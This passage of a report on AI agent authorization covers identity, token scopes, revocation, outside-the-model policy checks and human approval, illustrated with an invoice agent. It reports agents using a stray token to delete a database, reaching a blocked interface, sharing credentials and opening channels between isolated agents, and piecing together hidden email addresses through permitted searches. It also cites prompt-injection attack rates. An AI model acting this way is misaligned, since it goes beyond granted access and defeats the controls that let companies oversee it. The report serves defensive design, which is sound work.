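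## Whose authority does an agent act under, and how is it withdrawn?

A permission check depends on knowing who is asking. If the invoice agent logs in as the clerk, the ledger applies the clerk's permissions to everything the agent does. The company could instead use a service account (a login meant for software) that several programs share, or give the agent its own identity.

### Three ways to log in

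| | The clerk's account | A shared service account | The agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the clerk can | Everything that any program on the account needs | Only what the company gives this agent |
| What the log shows | The clerk's name, whoever acted | One account name for every program | The agent's name, plus the name of anyone it acted for |
| What happens when the clerk leaves | The agent stops, unless someone keeps her account open | Nothing, even if she knows the password | The agent keeps working, but needs a new owner if she was responsible for it |

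The clerk's account is the quickest to set up, but when something goes wrong, it's hard to tell whether she or the agent did it. Suppose the ledger records that the clerk changed a supplier's bank details at 2:14 am. She was asleep and the agent works at night, but the log has only her name, so she can't prove that she didn't make the change. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts and reports that people now commonly share their credentials with agents. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her local account creates the same problem.

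Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, takes a similar view in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

A shared service account keeps working when staff change, but it has the combined permissions of every program that uses it. If the invoice agent shares one with the payroll export, the agent can read salaries. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that shared secrets erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete. When someone who knows the password leaves, the company has to change it in every program at once, or any program still using the old password, such as the payroll export, will stop working.

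Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a stated purpose. The log should record the agent, its role, the data it used, what it did, and the person it acted for. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax distinguishes a job for the business from a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets for every customer runs under its own identity alone, while an agent that changes servers for an engineer also carries the engineer's identity and may do only what both the agent and the engineer are allowed to do.

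The invoice agent does both kinds of work. It matches bills every night for the business and runs searches for the finance manager when she requests them.

A separate identity makes the log clearer, but it doesn't narrow the agent's access unless someone chooses narrower permissions. Microsoft describes how access grows without anyone planning it. A team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds a broader role than the work needs.

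An agent's identity can also remain after the agent is gone. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists orphaned identities and dormant credentials among the risks of agents, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. When an employee resigns, the personnel department normally tells IT. But a developer can create or delete an agent inside an application without involving any central identity system, as Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*.

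### The confused deputy

A log can identify the right agent without showing whose wishes the agent carried out. Norm Hardy described the original "confused deputy" in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing file.

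The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent that an attacker misuses through a minor tool. This agent is also a confused deputy. It has the authority to approve payments, so an attacker who lacks that authority needs only carefully worded requests to get one approved. Other agents have come to rely on its outputs and accept them without checking them.

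The organisation granted too much access, and it also never checked each request against the rights of whoever was behind it. Narrower access would reduce the damage but would not correct the second mistake. Suppose a warehouse assistant who is allowed to see deliveries but not prices asks the invoice agent what the company pays for boxes. The agent needs that price for its own work, so it could answer even if it had access only to what its work requires.

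### The overlap rule

The remedy is to count the requester's limits along with the agent's. Thakker's rule combines the person and the agent. Zhou and Zhang add the limits set by the task's grant, the organisation and the owners of data. Together these give four sets of permitted actions, and the agent may do only what lies in all of them:

authority = user ∩ agent ∩ task ∩ owner

Here "user" means what the person making the request may do, "agent" means the most the company would ever let this agent do, "task" means what the current grant covers, and "owner" means what the owner of the data or system allows.

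| Request | User | Agent | Task | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance manager asks for the packaging supplier's open order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| A warehouse assistant asks for the agreed price | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| The manager asks for a draft payment of €7,000 | Yes | Yes | No, the limit is €5,000 | Yes | Refused |
| The manager asks for a list of salaries | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |
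| The manager asks the agent to have an online service summarise a supply contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the contract forbids sharing it | Refused |

For amounts of money, the overlap is the smallest limit. The agent may pay up to €5,000 if the manager's limit is €50,000, the company's limit for the agent is €10,000, the task's limit is €5,000, and the bank's limit for online payments is €20,000. If the manager moves to a job with a €2,000 limit, the agent's limit should fall to €2,000 on the same day, without anyone editing the grant.

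The rule works only when the system can identify who is really asking. If an agent working for the finance manager reads a supplier's email containing a hidden instruction, the system still treats her as the user, and her authority is broad. The overlap stops the agent from exceeding its granted authority, but not from misusing that authority. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST, too, expects no single measure to stop a confused deputy. NIST recommends a combination that includes least privilege, proper delegation, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

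### How a token carries the grant

Most online services let software in with an access token, which a program presents with each request in place of a password. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing tokens. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent's software asks the company's login service for access to the ledger.
2. The finance manager logs in there and agrees. The agent never sees her password.
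3. The login service issues a token with an expiry time and a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read orders" and "draft payments".
4. The ledger checks the token on each request and refuses anything outside its scopes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, relies on the same method. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as MCP's primary way of authorising agents. MCP also lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent could use this feature to ask for the manager's password and go back to using a borrowed login, so the protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

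Many agents still carry an API key instead, a fixed code that often gives access to a whole service and works until someone cancels it. The service can't identify who is using the key. Ordinary tokens also work for anyone who holds them. PocketOS lost its database after an agent found such a token in an unrelated file. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another. According to an investigation by the research organisation METR, cited by Biometric Update, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation set up a channel between them, and about 700 joined the attack.

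Short expiry times limit how long a stolen token is useful, but agents often also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens. Thakker calls the refresh token "a long-lived secret by another name". A stronger protection ties each token to a secret cryptographic key, so a copy of the token is useless to a program without the key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

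The company can also keep tokens away from the agent altogether. A proxy, a program between the agent and the ledger, can add a short-lived token to each request, so the agent has no token to leak. Thakker warns, however, that a proxy that adds credentials to any request is a confused deputy. The proxy needs a list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each agent, or one hijacked agent can use everything the proxy can reach.

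### What a scope leaves out

Zhou and Zhang describe a case where an agent can exceed its grant even though every component works correctly. A user allows the agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient, but the credential permits the agent to "send mail" without either limit. The mail service verifies the credential and would deliver any message to any recipient.

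The invoice agent's grant has the same problem. "Draft payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers on file, for settling invoices, until 31 March" might become a token with the scope "payments: write". The expiry date survives, but the amount, the recipients and the purpose do not. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that a faithful translation has to meet:

what the controls allow ⊆ what the approved policy allows

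The controls may be stricter than the policy, even if that prevents some useful work, but they must never be looser. If the token can't carry the €5,000 limit, the payment system or a proxy in front of it has to enforce it.

Among newer standards, NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more specific permissions than fixed scopes. A token could then specify a supplier and an amount. Transaction Tokens, still in development, would pass the details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents. AuthZEN gives services a standard way to check with a central policy system whether to allow a request. These standards help only if the ledger and the bank support them, and older accounting software often won't.

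Even a detailed token depends on an accurate description of the tool. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list what each tool may read, whom it may send data to, and what it may change. If a currency converter started forwarding invoices to an outside firm, its name and inputs might stay the same, and the old permission would now cover a disclosure nobody had approved. An effect contract would reveal the change only if someone updated it.

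### Passing authority to a sub-agent

When the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read a supply contract, it should give the sub-agent a token with narrower permissions than its own, for example one that allows reading only that contract and expires after 15 minutes. Handing over its own token would be simplest, but the sub-agent could then draft payments.

Some tokens prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has. Any holder of a Macaroon, one such token, can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them because each restriction changes the token's cryptographic signature. The contract reader could narrow its token to page 41 for another sub-agent, but it couldn't add access to the payment form. CAPMAS, a research system covered in Zhou and Zhang's survey, combines these tokens with automatic selection of scopes to fit the task. The cryptography prevents authority from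 growing as tokens are passed on, but it doesn't ensure that the first scope was right. If a model chooses a scope covering all contracts when the task needs only one, every later token may be too broad.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let agents delegate without approval only if each delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. With that record, an investigator could trace a payment back through the contract reader and the invoice agent to the finance manager.

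Smaller tokens don't protect a limit that several agents share. Suppose the manager allows €5,000 for emergency boxes, and the invoice agent sends two sub-agents to different sellers with a €5,000 token each. They can spend €10,000 together without either exceeding its own limit. Splitting the money into €2,500 each would prevent this, but then neither could buy a batch for €4,000. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent checks the balance and reserves money in one step before it spends.

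Retries can also break the limit. If a purchase times out, it may still have gone through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same reference number, so the seller can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change the quantity or try another seller, so nothing connects the second purchase to the first.

Bounded Agents, another system in the survey, keeps a history of each session and a budget, and blocks prohibited combinations of actions. It could stop an agent from reading a rival's prices and then emailing a supplier, but its guarantee depends on someone having written adequate restrictions.

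### Withdrawing a grant

At 10:20, the finance manager discovers that the agent has been misreading invoices and cancels its credential. Whether that stops a given task depends on how far the task has progressed.

| Work under way at 10:20 | Does cancelling the credential stop it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next ledger search | Yes, if the ledger checks whether the credential is still valid | A check on every request |
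| A session with an hour-long token | Often not until the token expires | Shorter tokens, or a ledger that asks the login service each time |
| A sub-agent with its own token | Only if the system links the two tokens | A record of every token that came from the grant |
| A payment in the bank's queue | No | Cancelling it at the bank |
| Prices already in the context window | No | Ending the session, or blocking their release |
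| An email already delivered | No | Nothing can recall it |

An agent can often keep working after the manager withdraws its grant, until its current token expires, because many services check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired. Checking with the login service each time is slower. With hour-long tokens, an agent that enters 200 invoices an hour could enter up to 200 more after the withdrawal. With five-minute tokens, it could enter about 17 more, but it would have to renew its token 288 times a day instead of 24. The company must also cancel the refresh token, or the agent can keep getting new tokens.

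Some systems save the permission decision itself. The cyber agencies describe an organisation that adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent without a thorough review, and gives the component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on saved decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central system check identity and authorisation on every request. This makes revocation almost immediate, but every agent stops if the central system fails.

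Several agents may use the same sub-agent. If the contract reader also works for a purchasing agent, shutting it down would interrupt work the company still wants. VERA, a research proposal, represents delegations as a network of links. When the manager cancels the invoice agent's link to the contract reader, the contract reader stays available as long as another valid link leads to it.

Suppose the agent sent a request for a €4,200 payment at 10:19 and hasn't received a reply. Withdrawing the grant prevents a second attempt, but the manager still doesn't know whether the money has left. Zhou and Zhang recommend asking the service that received the request and, until it answers, recording the payment as possibly made. If the company returned the €4,200 to the budget before then, another agent could spend it again.

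A grant may also need to shrink even when nobody has decided to withdraw it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. If the company tested the invoice agent with one model and the software supplier then switches to another, the old test results may no longer apply. The agent might then be allowed only to draft payments, not send them, until the company repeats the tests.

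Authority gets a new version number each time it changes, so a check just before a queued action takes effect can block the action if it was approved under an older version. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading. It also depends on someone declaring which evidence supports which permission, and if they forget to declare a link, the old authority would stay in place.

Microsoft advises companies to practise revoking an agent's access by disabling its identity and replacing its credentials. The wholesaler could usefully run a drill in which it withdraws the grant while the agent has a sub-agent running and a payment waiting, to see what still goes through. Microsoft also notes that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

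### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is trying to write practical instructions for applying existing standards to agents. In the center's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions. How can a company establish least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do? How should it issue, update and revoke an agent's keys? How can an agent prove its authority for one specific action?

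Besides OAuth and MCP, the paper considers SPIFFE, which gives running programs a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems. SCIM could help with the orphaned identities by letting the company remove a retired agent from the ledger, the mailbox and the payment system together. The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources out of the initial project, so the project would not cover how the wholesaler should identify an agent that the packaging supplier sent to chase a late payment.

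NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. NIST has decided to cover consumers' agents as well as companies' own. Consumers' agents are harder to cover because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it apart from the customer.

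Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

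The work is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI). NIST intends to finish the project with a voluntary practice guide, with example systems built from commercially available products.

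## Should limits sit in the agent's instructions or outside the model?

A token can identify the agent making a request but still grant broad permissions, so something else has to enforce the finer limits. For example, if the invoice agent must never change a supplier's bank details, the company can write that rule into the agent's instructions, rely on the model's training, or put ordinary software between the agent and the ledger to refuse any call that breaks the rule.

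### One rule in three places

| | Instructions | Training | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can take into account | Any rule that someone can put into words, and everything in the context window | General habits, such as distrusting commands in an email, but not this company's own rules | The proposed call, its arguments, and any records the check can look up |
| How it fails | The model misreads the rule, or follows a forged email instead | The model meets a case unlike its training, or a new version behaves differently | Nobody wrote the right rule, or the change reaches the ledger by another route |
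| How the company would notice | A supplier complains about a missing payment | The same, unless the company tests each new model | Wrong refusals show up in the log; a wrong "allow" looks like any other permitted call |

Instructions cover the widest range of cases. A model given a rule about changes of bank details can recognise one in a supplier's email that says only "please use the account below from now on". But the same model also interprets forged emails, so a successful injection can make it ignore the rule. The model can also break the rule by mistake, without any attacker, as SaaStr found after giving eleven warnings in capital letters.

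Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured how much written rules help. They gave some agents six rules about handling data and gave others only a role and a set of tools. With the rules, exact protected values appeared in 3.7% of final answers, compared with 27.5% without them. But protected data still entered the context window in 52.1% of runs, down only from 55.1%, and forbidden changes went through in 5.5%, down from 8.1%. This is awkward for a company because people mostly read what an agent writes and rarely check what it did.

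Training against prompt injection works better, though not perfectly. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) ran the AgentDojo attacks against several models with no other defence. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o, 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model with extra training against injection. Adding a check outside the model reduced the last two figures to 0.5% and 0.3%, so the two kinds of protection together work better than training alone.

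But training doesn't include the company's own decisions, and a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to what it will do. Millstone and colleagues cite tests in which models that refused a request in text did not reliably refuse to make the matching tool call.

### Singapore's preference for fixed limits

IMDA advises organisations to prefer fixed system-level rules over instructions to the model, especially for higher-risk actions. If a tool offers only read access, the agent can't write through it, no matter what text it has processed. IMDA also considers a procedure more robust when developers build it into the workflow than when the agent is prompted to follow it. Fixed rules are also more consistent, it says, because instructions tend to vary between users. The clerk and the finance manager might word the bank details rule differently, but a rule in the ledger applies to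 both.

IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model-based safeguard can work best. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) provides some support for this. It compared several decision systems on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed on all of them. The systems with fixed rules were more cautious than the two people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the people's decisions.

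Deciding whether a supplier's excuse for a higher price is believable needs that kind of judgement, but the bank details rule doesn't, because it concerns one field in a database.

One of IMDA's case studies relies heavily on fixed limits. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses, and the largest total transfer allowed. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits. It also withholds salaries and account numbers from the agent, which works only with reference codes and so can't leak them.

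### From a proposed call to a log entry

Suppose a forged email leads the model to request a new account number for the packaging supplier. In a design like VeriWeave Govern, the following happens:

1. The agent's software sends the proposed call to the check before anything runs. The call names a tool, "update supplier", and its arguments: the supplier, the field "bank account" and the new number.
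2. The check adds facts that the agent can't choose, such as its verified identity and the time.
3. The check looks up every rule that matches. One allows the agent to edit supplier records, and another forbids changes to bank details.
4. The check combines the rules. A refusal outranks a request for human review, and both outrank permission, so the order of the rules in the file makes no difference.
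5. The check refuses the call, and the ledger never receives it.
6. The log records the call, the matching rules, the reasons and the version of the policy.

If Q is the set of rules that match a call x, the decision is:

- D(x) = refuse, if any rule in Q refuses
- D(x) = ask, if no rule refuses but a rule in Q requires review, evidence is missing, or Q is empty
- D(x) = allow, otherwise

| Proposed call | Matching rules | Decision |
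|---|---|---|
| Change the packaging supplier's account number | May edit supplier records; may not change bank details | Refuse |
| Draft a payment of €1,840 with an order on file | May draft payments up to €5,000 if an order exists | Allow |
| Draft the same payment without an order | The same rule, but the evidence is missing | Ask the clerk |
| Merge two suppliers' records | None | Ask the clerk |

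Designers disagree about how to handle a call that no rule covers. Progent refuses it, which saves the clerk's time but also blocks legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. Designers also disagree about what to tell the agent after a refusal. Progent gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments, whereas Millstone and colleagues' system returns only a generic failure. An explanation helps an agent finish a legitimate task, but it also helps an attacker learn where the limits are.

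VeriWeave Govern makes its log hard to alter unnoticed by giving each entry a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But an attacker with full control of the log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere or sign the entries.

To find the matching rules, the check has to know what a call affects. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, leave this to each application, which arranges its resources in a tree and translates every call into the permissions it needs. For the ledger, one permission might be:

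Supplier(packaging)::BankDetails, read

AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call needs, separately for each kind of action, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Reading the account number leaves nothing, so AC4A allows it. Changing the number needs "write" permission on the same resource, which no grant covers, so AC4A blocks it. This check depends on the ledger correctly translating calls into the permissions they need. If the ledger wrongly described "update supplier" as needing permission only for the address, AC4A would allow the change to the account number.

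A company shouldn't assume that its agent software already makes such checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise individual calls by default. Developers can often add a check without rebuilding the agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this with Pi, a toolkit for coding agents. Pi lets developers add code that blocks a call before it runs and sends the model the reason.

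### Who writes the policy

People can write the rules themselves, which is slow but predictable. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the owner of the data sets the limits for all agents, and whoever builds a particular agent can only tighten them. For example, the finance manager could forbid all agents to change bank details, and a developer in another department couldn't lift that ban for a new agent.

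The rules people want agents to follow are often complicated. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public software projects. In 90% of the projects, some rules depended on order, such as running the tests before submitting code. More than 40% had rules with nested conditions. A plain list of permitted tools can't express either kind of rule.

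#### Policies that a model derives from the task

In Progent, a model writes the policy from the user's request, before it has read any outside text. For one invoice, it might allow a draft payment only when the supplier is the packaging company and the amount is at most €1,840. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then works out whether the new policy P′ would allow any call that the old policy P refused. With A(P) as the set of calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only if:

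A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that widens the policy needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes did this. A forged email might still lead the model to propose permission to change bank details, but the solver would flag the proposal and someone could reject it.

But the solver compares the new policy with the old one, not with what the user wanted, so a mistake in the first policy can survive every later check. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. The policies that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for Progent and AC4A allowed the correct payment, but also 0, 0.01 and 12,000. AC4A's policy is based only on the request and the tool descriptions, and the request didn't state the new rent.

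The model that writes the policy can also misunderstand the task in the same way as the model that carries it out. Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to "settle the packaging account", meaning one overdue bill. If both models take this to mean every open bill, the agent will propose too many payments and the policy will allow them all. Writing the policy before reading untrusted text protects against injection but doesn't prevent this error.

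FAVA shows how a rule can be lost before exact checking begins. A model extracts the rules from ordinary language, and a solver applies them. In one failure, the model overlooked a software project's rules about testing and exports. This left the solver with no rules to enforce, so it correctly reported no violations.

MiniScope starts from the agent's proposed plan and selects permissions to cover it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it chooses among the possible sets by minimising an objective function. But Zhou and Zhang point out that even the smallest set of permissions for a plan can be too large if the plan is bad. For example, an agent that plans to use an online verification service needs permission to upload the invoice, even though it could have searched the ledger instead.

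#### Rules learned from past choices

Permission Assistant, another research system, uses the request, the user's profile and earlier decisions to predict whether the user would allow a call. This could spare the clerk many repeated questions, but it can also reproduce her bad habits. If she has approved every change of bank details without phoning the supplier, a system trained on her decisions would probably approve the forged one.

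Fixed and learned rules can work together. Janus, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies a user's standing rules first and passes only the calls those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can ask the user. The wholesaler could likewise make the bank details rule a fixed one and let predictions handle routine questions, such as which folder to search.

### What the checks stop, and what they cost

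Progent has the best published balance between security and usefulness. Shi and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, a second set of simulated attacks covering ten kinds of agent. On AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded with Progent in place, compared with 39.9% without it. On ASB, 3.9% succeeded with it and 70.3% without. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the test automatically approved every change that widened the policy. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. GPT-4o is an old model that falls for many of these attacks, so the gain would be smaller with a current one.

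Besides allowing or refusing access, the system by Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data can narrow a search before it runs, remove records and fields from the result, and mask what remains. They tested it on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking requests, with four models and three runs per task.

| Outcome | Six written rules only | The same rules plus the outside check |
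|---|---|---|
| Protected data exposed or a forbidden change made | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change made | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the task asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did the permitted work without a violation | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The test exaggerates the drop from 79.1% to 60.9%. Ten of the 71 tasks required something the policy forbade and two required something it put on hold, so an agent behind the check couldn't complete them. Most requests in ordinary work would presumably be harmless, but only five of the test's tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to show how often the check would get in the way.

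In the same experiment, a second model reviewed the agent's messages instead. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 58.6% of those runs had a violation, compared with none behind the outside check. The reviewer read each message only after the data had reached the agent and the change had gone through.

FAVA's results are less encouraging than its 90.5% accuracy across 801 cases suggests. It blocked 98.9% of the forbidden actions but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. In the two test sets written in ordinary language, it allowed only 3 of the 72 harmless actions. It made the right decision in 500 of the 576 cases in those two sets, while a check that refused everything would have been right in 504.

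FAVA refuses whenever the extracted description of a task looks sensitive or ambiguous, and the model that extracts it often makes harmless tasks look that way. In one case, FAVA blocked an apology because the text quoted the offensive remark being apologized for. The problem was this extraction step, not the solver, which typically took less than a millisecond per decision. An invoice agent behind such a check would be very safe but would complete almost no work.

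### What an outside check misses

An outside check covers only the calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools, but that setup misses tools built into the agent product. In the PocketOS case, the agent got past Railway's protections by calling an older interface. If the invoice agent can run commands on a computer that also stores the ledger's password, it could write to the database without using the "update supplier" tool. Millstone and colleagues therefore keep the password behind the check.

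One call can also have several effects. If the agent corrects a supplier's address and the ledger's "save" function replaces the whole record, a check that treats the call as an address change will also let it overwrite the account number. Tool descriptions are rarely detailed enough to prevent this. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, in which only 234 declared the structure of their output. Zhou and Zhang suggest looking for hidden effects by analysing a tool's code, running it in an isolated environment, and comparing its behaviour after each update.

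The hardest cases are harmful sequences of permitted calls. Without changing the packaging supplier's bank details, the agent might create a new supplier with a similar name and the fraudster's account number, move the open order to it, and draft the payment. None of these calls breaks the rule. *CreepScope* (2026) draws a general distinction between authorising each call correctly and keeping an agent to least privilege over a whole task.

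Millstone and colleagues saw a sequence of this kind in their tests. The agent wasn't allowed to see certain email addresses, but it could still search by them. It asked how many records matched "@partner", then "yara", then "singh", and got two, one and one. The rules allowed each search, but together the searches revealed part of what the check was hiding. In four of 1,065 runs behind the check, agents worked out a complete protected address from a visible name and the organisation's usual format.

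Some checks keep a history, as Bounded Agents does. Zhou and Zhang also describe SEAgent, which looks for prohibited patterns in a graph of agents' interactions, and VIGIL, which checks the order of events and where values came from. With a suitable rule, such a system could refuse to pay any supplier that the agent created the same day.

### Testing what is still possible

Security testers usually plant an attack, run the agent and count the harm. If the model ignores the forged email, the check is never used, and the test counts as a success even if the check would have allowed the change. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should therefore count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as those that occur. An unauthorised change that today's model doesn't make may still happen after the company switches models or an attacker finds better wording.

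Ajar tests this by putting calls directly to the check without running the agent. Sharma and colleagues took the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and generated 3,551 different calls, some that a task needed and many that it didn't. Each unneeded call has a weight for the harm it could do: 1 for a harmless read, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The measure of what remains open is:

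leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls

Suppose the invoice agent attempts two calls it doesn't need: reading another supplier's order (weight 1) and paying an unknown account (weight 27). Leakage is 3.6% (1/28) if the check allows only the read, and 96.4% (27/28) if it allows only the payment.

The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or judging the calls. The first and last rows are reference points that Sharma and colleagues built.

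| Check | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without the check | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tool names | 35.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | – | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
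| Permission Assistant with past decisions | 2.2% | 87.7% | – | – |
| Exact arguments, taken from the correct solutions | 0.2% | 91% | – | – |

Controlling only which tools an agent has leaves more than a third of the weighted harm possible. AC4A and Progent leak almost equally, but agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent. Security and usefulness therefore don't trade off in any fixed way, so a company has to measure both. AC4A's poor result is more credible because Sharma led the work on both AC4A and Ajar.

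The order of the four systems in the middle of the table is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. AC4A's leakage also ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs with identical inputs, because the model wrote different policies each time. AgentDojo's own scoring confirmed only 27% of the labels for needed and unneeded calls, and the rest are based on how Sharma and colleagues constructed each call. Permission Assistant's result with past decisions also looks better than it should, because those decisions were taken from the test's correct answers rather than made by busy people.

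The last row is the most useful one for the wholesaler. A policy that specifies the exact arguments can be strict and still allow most of the work. Nobody knows these arguments in advance for open-ended tasks, but the company usually knows them for an invoice, because the correct account number is in the ledger and the expected amount is on the order. No model has to write the policy in that case.

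Zhou and Zhang want future tests to accept any authorised way of completing a task, and to count blocked attempts, completed violations and wrongly refused legitimate plans separately. The tests should also include timeouts, withdrawn grants and agents working at the same time, because a smooth run never triggers these problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests also measuring the delay and the burden on users.

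The wholesaler can run a small version of such a test in an afternoon. It would send its check every kind of call that could redirect a supplier's money, including a full save of the record, a bulk import, the creation of a new supplier with a known supplier's name, and a call through any older interface the ledger still supports. It would also send twenty ordinary calls that should pass. Because the test doesn't run a model, it is cheap enough to repeat whenever someone changes the policy or updates the ledger.

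## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

When a check outside the model can't settle a case, the clerk has to decide. Each approval request takes some of her time and protects the company only if she reads it.

### Four levels of involvement

IMDA describes four ways to divide the work between a person and an agent.

| Level | What the person does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
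| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | The clerk confirms each search, draft and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over | She confirms every payment and every change to the ledger |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | She confirms large payments and bills the agent can't match |
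| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work later | She checks a sample of payments each week |

One agent can work at several levels. The invoice agent might search the ledger freely but wait for the clerk before every large payment.

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as sending a message or making a payment. It also suggests requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases the agent makes without asking.

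Taken literally, the rule about irreversible actions would require the clerk to approve every email and payment. The company could narrow the rule to payments that are above a certain amount or go to new suppliers. Ordinary code can apply the test for unusual behaviour, for example by flagging a bill that is twice the supplier's average.

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. An unattended Claude Code run that needs approval waits until someone opens the session and responds, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Either way, if an agent works at night, some bills will have to wait until morning.

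### What reviewing costs

The wholesaler's 2,000 monthly invoices come to about 95 per working day. If the agent takes five steps on each and the clerk approves every step, she gets almost 500 requests a day. At 30 seconds each:

500 × 30 seconds = 15,000 seconds, or 4 hours 10 minutes

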